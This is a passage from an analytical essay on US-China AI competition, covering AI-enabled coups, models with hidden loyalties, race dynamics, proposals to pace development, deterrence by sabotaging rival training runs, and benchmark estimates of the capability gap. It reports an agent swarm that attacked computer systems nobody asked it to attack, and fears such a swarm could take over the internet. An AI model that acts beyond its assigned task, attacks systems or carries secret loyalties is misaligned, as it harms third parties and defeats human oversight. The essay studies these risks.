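A takeover can be gradual. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Venezuela to show how an elected leader can hollow out courts and a legislature. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and in 2004 his allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. In 2017, under his successor, the court briefly took over the legislature's powers. Chávez needed years and thousands of willing officials. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might let a small elite gather extreme power without any coup, because checks and balances evolved "to work at human speeds". *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that democracy is a historical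 exception and that the conditions that sustained it may not survive automation.

The argument is weakest on physical force. Armies will not replace most of their soldiers soon, and until they do, a plotter has to worry that soldiers might resist. Davidson and his colleagues answer that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene. That is true, but those coups still needed some soldiers to take part. The argument is more convincing about replacing office staff than replacing soldiers, because software can already read files, sort names and draft orders.

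### Which mechanisms apply to China

In China, an openly loyal AI workforce would mainly remove the informal restraints that Amodei worries about losing, while in the United States it could overturn formal limits that still work.

Hidden loyalties in AI models matter more where an open order would be refused, because a plotter has to act in secret. An American president who asked a company for a model loyal to him personally would risk a leak, a lawsuit or impeachment. Chinese leaders already demand loyalty to the party openly, in published rules, but they still have reason to fear hidden loyalties, since a rival faction or a company chief might plant one in a model to use against them.

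Exclusive access is currently more of an American problem. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, whereas many strong Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers can't monopolise them. The Chinese Communist Party could change that by ordering companies to stop publishing. Davidson adds that someone who seized power in the leading country could then use its AI to dominate other countries, which is a reason to worry most about that country. A larger American lead, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei want, would therefore make a coup in Washington matter more to the rest of the world.

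### Courts, elections and companies that can refuse

Defenders of the American system reply that its checks make misuse less likely, easier to detect and easier to correct, and they have good evidence. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he returned the mills. Presidents also face elections and term limits, and newspapers can publish information that officials want to hide.

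American companies can also refuse government demands and say so publicly. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and it kept arguing its case after the Pentagon blacklisted it. Americans could therefore learn about a dispute that China's secrecy rules would probably have hidden.

A second dispute involving Anthropic, in June 2026, shows both how these checks work and where they fail. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national anywhere without a licence. He threatened criminal penalties but gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reporters had a copy of the letter within days, and Anthropic publicly called the order disproportionate. An administration official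 then blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling security flaws (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By 30 June the Commerce Department had lifted the order after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

This episode shows how much power the executive has over an AI company, though it does not amount to state misuse, since governments may license exports. No judge had to approve the order first, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone on the day it received the letter. The department that issued the order also withdrew it, and public argument may have contributed to that decision.

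### Secret programmes, foreign operations and emergencies

Secrecy weakens nearly every check. For years the NSA collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when, and for how long. From 2006 judges on a secret court repeatedly approved the programme after hearing only the government's side. The public learned of it from Snowden in 2013, an appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. The checks eventually worked only because one contractor had seen the documents and chosen to leak them. If AI had done his job, there might have been nobody to leak them. This is the strongest link between this history and what Davidson and his colleagues predict.

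Checks on operations abroad are weaker still. American law lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Foreigners outside the country can't vote and have few constitutional rights to assert in American courts, so a Chinese engineer whose network the NSA has entered has almost no protection there. Congress's intelligence committees review covert operations, but mostly behind closed doors, and voters seldom punish a president for hacking a rival. Pointing to checks and balances is therefore a good response to fears of dictatorship at home but a poor one to Beijing's complaint.

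Courts have not always restrained presidents in emergencies. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But in 1942 the government had begun to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and in 1944 the Court upheld the order that had forced them from their homes. Congress did not formally apologise until 1988. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess a president who says the country is in danger, and the president usually knows more about the danger than they do.

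AI could make court delays more harmful. Drexel complains that the United States leaves courts to work out, after the fact, what existing law allows AI to do, whereas China plans how AI will serve the party. His point is about values in general, but relying on courts after the fact also means that they may act too late to prevent harm. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills after about two months, which was soon enough for the mills to be returned. The same delay might be too long if a president had used AI in the meantime to identify the organisers of every protest and have them arrested.

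A company's refusal also has limits. It makes misuse harder to hide, but it prevents misuse only if nobody else will supply a good enough model. The Pentagon cleared SpaceXAI's Grok for classified settings while it was shutting out Anthropic. The government doesn't need any company's permission to use an open-weight model.

### How other countries see the two powers

For most other governments, the practical question is whether American or Chinese power over them is easier to live with. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American chip controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the rivalry because both make equipment that China needs. He expects even American allies to know less and less about how close the leading companies are to artificial general intelligence. He also claims that the companies building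 China's most advanced models have little or no connection to its military. The PLA has adopted DeepSeek's models, but this does not disprove his claim, since anyone can download them.

Lutnick's order in June 2026 made this dependence obvious. It applied to citizens of friendly countries as much as to China's, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* asked how far a country could rely on AI that a government order might cut off. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos Preview with a few Indian organisations when the order came.

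Beijing presents itself as the alternative. "AI should not be owned by major countries," Mao Ning said in June (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). She promoted a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an open and equal forum. The offer has practical appeal because nobody can recall a copy of an open-weight model. Drexel thinks lower prices and similar experiences of development give China an advantage in poorer countries, although he fears that its "smart city" systems bring surveillance. Some importing governments want that surveillance and may not share his fear.

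China has used its control over supplies in much the same way, answering the American controls with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Triolo expected the bans to halt some production of electric cars. Governments such as India's and Japan's have good reason to distrust both powers as suppliers, even if they think one of them treats its own citizens far better.

### Whether both are equally likely to misuse AI

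These arguments show that both states could misuse frontier AI, but not that both are equally likely to. The likelihood depends on the kind of misuse. The two states are similarly likely to use it for hacking abroad, since both have the means and a long record of such hacking, and neither lets foreign victims hold it to account. China is much more likely to use it for repression at home, because its government already pursues repression as policy and no independent court can stop it.

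Seizing power is the hardest kind of misuse to compare between the two countries. A Chinese leader who used AI to entrench himself would face fewer obstacles, but he would be adding to power he largely has already. An American president would face far more obstacles, and would control stronger AI systems if he succeeded. Even if China is the greater danger today, a small chance of an American president seizing power this way justifies precautions.

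Davidson and his colleagues propose several safeguards that suit the American system. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors would search the models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the strongest systems. These measures would be easier to enforce in the United States, where auditors can publish unfavorable findings and companies can take the government to court. The American advantage over China still depends heavily on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. It will shrink as software takes over their jobs, unless the software can refuse too.

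## The case that the race is the greater danger

A third group of writers worries more about what both states will do to gain a lead in AI than about what either would do with it. Their concern is that a government that thinks it is losing the race may decide it can't spare the time to audit a model for hidden loyalties or train it to refuse unlawful orders.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country that starts one may lose it. The race could lead to a war that neither side planned. Developers who rush could also build systems that nobody can control, and then it would hardly matter which country built them.

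The argument that the race is the greater danger is mainly about accidents and unwanted wars, most of which fall outside state misuse because no government would have ordered them. A person can think these are a greater danger than deliberate abuse without trusting either government. But the race also makes deliberate abuse more likely, because frightened governments hack and sabotage more readily and find it easier to claim emergency powers at home.

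### The security dilemma

In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how fear produces conflict. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond in kind. Suppose a country fears invasion and doubles its tank force. Its neighbour can't be sure the tanks are for defence, so it buys more tanks too. The first country now has more reason to be afraid than before, although neither wanted a war.

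Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. A fortress alarms neighbours much less than tanks do because it can't be used to invade them. When defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself without matching everything its rival buys, and it can safely wait in a crisis, which is dangerous when attack has the advantage. The dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive weapons look alike and striking first brings an advantage.

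AI does badly on the first count. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a company repairing its network and to a spy agency breaking into someone else's. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public as a precaution, but an official in Beijing could reasonably see it as a private American stock of software flaws. A data centre looks the same from a satellite whether it is training a medical model or one that plans air strikes. Even safety research that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better weapon.

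It is unclear whether AI will favour attack or defence. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect it to favour attackers, for example by finding the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligence. Fear of such an attack could still be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

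AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missile silos, which spy satellites can photograph. Tests of AI are imprecise, and the two governments may interpret the results differently. Rendall and colleagues worry that both could enter a war expecting to win, perhaps after a secret cyberattack has crippled one of them without its knowledge. They also fear that a race would push armies to automate decisions, including those about nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances against this, but the Soviet Union set a precedent with Dead Hand, a system for automating part of its nuclear retaliation.

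The American chip controls fit Jervis's pattern fairly well. Washington adopted them for protection, and they gave Beijing a strong reason to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict. Once that industry exists, the controls will give the United States less protection than it had at the start.

Jervis's argument explains conflict only between states that mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to conquer, the other is right to fear it, and restraint may invite an attack. Remler and Aschenbrenner could accept the argument and still deny that it describes Beijing. They would have a point about Taiwan, because the two governments want incompatible things there and reassurance can't remove the disagreement. His argument better describes the contest over chips and hacking tools, since much of what each side does there is a response to what it thinks the other could do.

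### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalized the worry about haste in a short game-theory paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before the present rivalry, and its "teams" could be companies or countries.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

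Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety is:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Cutting safety isn't worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

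Take a leader with a capability of 0.7, a second team with 0.5, and an enmity of 1. The lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety is also 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader tried to be more careful and chose 0.5, its score would fall to 0.2. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would do so, because it prefers a 30 percent chance of its own success to a rival's victory that it values at nothing. Changing the lead and then the enmity gives these results:

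| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, doubling the lead (Δ) helps exactly as much as halving the enmity (e), so both camps can cite it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls for a "healthy lead", which would raise Δ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e through measures such as building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

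### What the model implies for the two countries

The paper treats lead and enmity as separate numbers, but one policy can change both. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If new chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also anger Beijing and raise enmity to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3. Nobody has measured how much the real controls changed either number. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The answer could determine whether that advantage would make anyone safer.

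Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, e, but the inequality above uses only the second team's. While the United States leads, the relevant e is therefore how bad an American victory looks to Beijing, and American dread of a Chinese victory doesn't enter the inequality. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave China's government alone would lower e if Beijing believed it, while Amodei's wish to undermine autocracies from within would raise it.

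The second-ranked team need not be Chinese, either. By September 2026 the closest competitors of each leading American company were other American companies, so a comfortable national lead over China would do little to make them more cautious unless they stopped undercutting one another. The pressure on a leader depends on the ratio of its rival's distance to the enmity between them, so a hated rival far behind can exert as much pressure as a tolerable one close by. Adding teams generally increases the danger. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

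More surprisingly, with the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Openness about capabilities might therefore do harm. The model does not cover openness about precautions, which are probably what an inspector would most want to check.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure the American lead or Chinese enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and because the model assumes that safety work always slows development. That assumption is too strong, since customers don't want an AI system that ignores their instructions. Amodei has long hoped that companies would compete on safety for this reason. The model also covers only accidental disasters. Deliberate abuse by the winner enters only through the enmity term, e, as a reason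 to fear losing.

### Whether China is racing

A model of an AI race is of little use if only one country is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of two countries racing to superintelligence is largely an American one, with little evidence that China's government shares the goal. He considers the story dangerous because people who believe it may bring the race about. Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, also questioned the idea of a race in "The Myth of the AI Race", published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He doubts that either country can achieve true technological dominance.

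The best support for this argument is that the two countries have different priorities. In the Brookings discussion, Kyle Chan contrasted American laboratories, which are pursuing general intelligence, with Chinese policymakers, who want AI in factories and hospitals. These are two different contests. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026), a record of a conference held in Washington that April, reports that the political scientist Jeff Ding calls the second a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the slow spread of a technology through an economy. A few months' lead in the best model matters much less in such a contest, because hospitals and factories take years to change how they work.

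American executives have promoted the story. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against AI safety regulation. At the Washington conference, the researcher Samm Sacks said that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests", though a warning that serves those interests may still be true.

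The story of a race already affects policy, whatever its origin. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". One answer at the conference was that "rivalry" is the right word because both sides believe in it. If so, pointing out that the race began as an exaggeration will no longer be enough to stop it.

Those who want the United States to press ahead reply that China may race later, or may be racing in secret. Rendall and colleagues themselves say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on reaching superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going on to superintelligence. The Communist Party could quickly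 adopt these goals. A government that knew it was behind would also have good reason to hide a crash programme, so the lack of public evidence offers only limited reassurance.

Secrecy would be hard to keep up, however. A large project would need power stations, hundreds of engineers and many advanced chips, which China lacks. People would notice that the engineers had left their ordinary work. Outsiders could also watch for chips moving from commercial firms to a state laboratory, leading researchers who stop publishing, or a sudden end to open-weight releases.

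Public evidence from 2026 shows no clear sign that China's government was trying to reach superintelligence first, but that is little guide to what it will want in 2028. Washington could race now, or it could watch closely and keep the ability to speed up. Racing now gives Beijing a reason to race too. If Washington waits, it might notice a Chinese effort too late. During the Cold War, governments both overestimated and underestimated their rivals.

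### How far the United States could slow down

Opponents of American AI legislation argued that slowing down would hand the race to China, and Amodei once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that this argument was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he wanted to slow down anyway, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

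He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders check that they do. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

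Amodei writes that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. If they slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he calls for limits on chip sales and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. However, the last of his three steps needs the cooperation of the Chinese government, which these measures are meant to hold back.

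His figures are also hard to reconcile. Most estimates put Chinese models roughly six or seven months behind American ones. If American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, they can't gain a year or two by acting alone. They would need a much larger lead, an agreement with China, or some reason to think Chinese developers would slow down too.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that the United States would slow down even with a larger lead. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that the country should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she writes in ChinaTalk, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

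Qian thinks the difficulty is psychological. Chinese models keep trailing in tests, but people who fear losing look for a hidden Chinese advantage in talent, electricity, data, commercial use, open-weight models or the spread of AI through the economy. She considers many of these claims misleading and the rest mostly irrelevant to who has the best model. For example, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, despite the attention given to scientists who return to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Its censors and police collect a great deal of data, but developers increasingly improve models with specialised training material, some of which Chinese laboratories still buy from others.

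In the race model, a sufficient lead exists, because the leader takes full precautions once its lead, Δ, reaches e. In the model's terms, Qian observes that nobody in Washington will name e and that anxious officials keep lowering their estimates of Δ. Her evidence that no lead would satisfy them comes partly from a handful of conversations, and no American government has tested the claim by declaring a lead sufficient and then slowing down. But Amodei's phrase "as large as possible" supports her, since it sets no point at which widening the lead should stop. A policy that set a number in advance would answer her objection, for instance by committing American companies to use half of any lead found by independent testers for safety work.

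ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Chinese developers save effort by following closely behind American ones. They distil American models, buy older training material cheaply and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. By the same reasoning, faster American progress would speed up Chinese progress too.

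ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. Limiting the compute that American companies use, or their use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink their lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Making them hold finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because if testing took six more months, Chinese developers would also wait six more months for new models to learn from.

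The second option does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory, as ChinaTalk concedes, and an unreleased model can still cause an accident there. It would also leave Beijing guessing about what American companies had built but not released, and by Jervis's argument it would probably guess pessimistically. The estimate of Chinese dependence is also uncertain, because it relies on a calculation of how much the American advantage in compute should be worth and on scarce evidence about how much copying helps.

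Ordinary safety rules would set the United States back far less than either kind of slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, and notes that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause as well. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that officials who cite China as a reason to reject every safety rule are wrong about most of them. It doesn't show that the United States could spare the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

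Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep rivals from overtaking it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. This objection weakens the case for the voluntary parts of the plan more than the case for pacing itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that by December 2026 Amodei had published a second essay proposing principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

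### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that can neither outrun its rival nor persuade it to slow down might try to stop it by force. "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper published in March 2025, proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had bought his "AI War" advertisement only weeks earlier. They call the system mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

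Under their scheme, any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project. Rivals would begin by spying on it, and might then sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres' power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers can already do much of this. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by building data centres far from cities, explaining in advance what would provoke an attack, and allowing some inspection. If the scheme worked, states would have less to gain by rushing, because none could expect its rivals to let it win.

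The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an unmistakable attack, but sabotage would have to come before the harm, based on a judgement about what a project would become. AI improves gradually, and a commercial laboratory training its next model may look much like a state preparing to dominate the world. A rival therefore risks attacking ordinary research if it acts early and acting too late if it waits for clear proof.

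Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme and whether leaders would dare to try sabotage. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. A trained model would be even harder to destroy, because its owner can keep copies elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that most people consider harmless.

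Leaders might accept that risk if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think leaders would be most likely to make such a decision if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They think most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. That makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also makes those leaders careless about losing control of their own systems.

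Threatening to sabotage a training run requires preparation, even if nobody carries out the threat. To be able to act at short notice, American agencies would have to break into Chinese data centres in peacetime and stay there, and Chinese agencies would have to do the same in the United States. Each side would find intruders in its most important computers and could not tell whether they were there to deter or to attack. If either state used AI for these break-ins, that would be state misuse under the ordinary test for hacking, and a policy of deterrence would make such misuse routine.

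Inspection is the most promising part of the proposal, because each government would learn what the other was building without breaking in. It also depends on their consent more than any other part does. If they trusted each other's inspectors, they would have much less need to threaten sabotage.

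## How large the capability gap is and whether it matters

Much of the argument so far depends on the size of the American lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years, Amodei wants American companies to spend their lead on safety work, and in the race model a bigger lead lets the front-runner take more care. Analysts usually measure the capability gap by taking the best Chinese model, finding when an American model first did equally well on the same tests, and counting the months between the two releases. Most such counts in 2026 came to between four and eight months, well short of the two years or so Aschenbrenner wanted.

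### How testers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the institute, American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the institute also compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, or eight points on the index. Points convert into months only loosely, because OpenAI took about eight months to gain roughly the same eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison of open and closed models is also an imperfect guide to China's position, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

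CAISI, the US government's testing body, downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. It combines the results using item response theory, a method that also has a long history in school exams. The method estimates an ability, A, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each task. On CAISI's scale:

odds of solving the task = 10^((A − D)/400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and a model 400 points stronger has a 91 percent chance. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took somewhat different tests.

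CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old at the time.

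Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for hacking in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer tests of this kind. From the two results, it estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

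Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap using Epoch's hacking index.

| Tester | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 on average |
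| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3, hacking | about 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some estimates of the gap disagree only because they were made at different times. The gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a good model and grows when an American company does, so an April estimate and a June estimate can both be right.

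The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which declared that the gap "has effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how a tester could reach that conclusion, or the opposite one, with the same model:

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
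|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The first two tests are too easy to separate good models from better ones, and they are public, so developers may have trained on the questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the American models score nearly twice as high on it. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that Z.ai could not have seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's own technical report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in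 the AI race*.

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of why a developer's own selection of benchmarks is weak evidence of the capability gap, which is also true when the developer is American. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American governments then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never achieved full control of the target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.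 Hacking is only one skill, and K3 may be closer to the frontier in others.

CAISI also has an interest in finding a wide gap, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and a wide gap makes those controls look successful. But AISI, which is part of another government, found nearly the same gap in hacking, and CAISI's newest estimate of the American lead is smaller than Epoch's.

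Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, makes scores harder to interpret. A distilled model may do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones, so a public benchmark could overstate the model's ability. This could explain the drop on PortBench, but ordinary overtraining on public tests would produce the same pattern.

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI can't fully account for unreleased models. A comparison that leaves out Mythos Preview, for example, makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Chinese companies may also hold back their best work. The gap that matters for state misuse is between the models each government can obtain, and outsiders can't measure that gap directly.

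### GLM-5.3 and cyber exploitation

The strongest evidence that China has nearly caught up in a dangerous field comes from one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

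On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, compared it with the company's own Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six successes could easily be luck. On Anthropic's own set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in four and Mythos Preview in six, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. These results therefore show a near-tie for only one Chinese company, on one kind of task.

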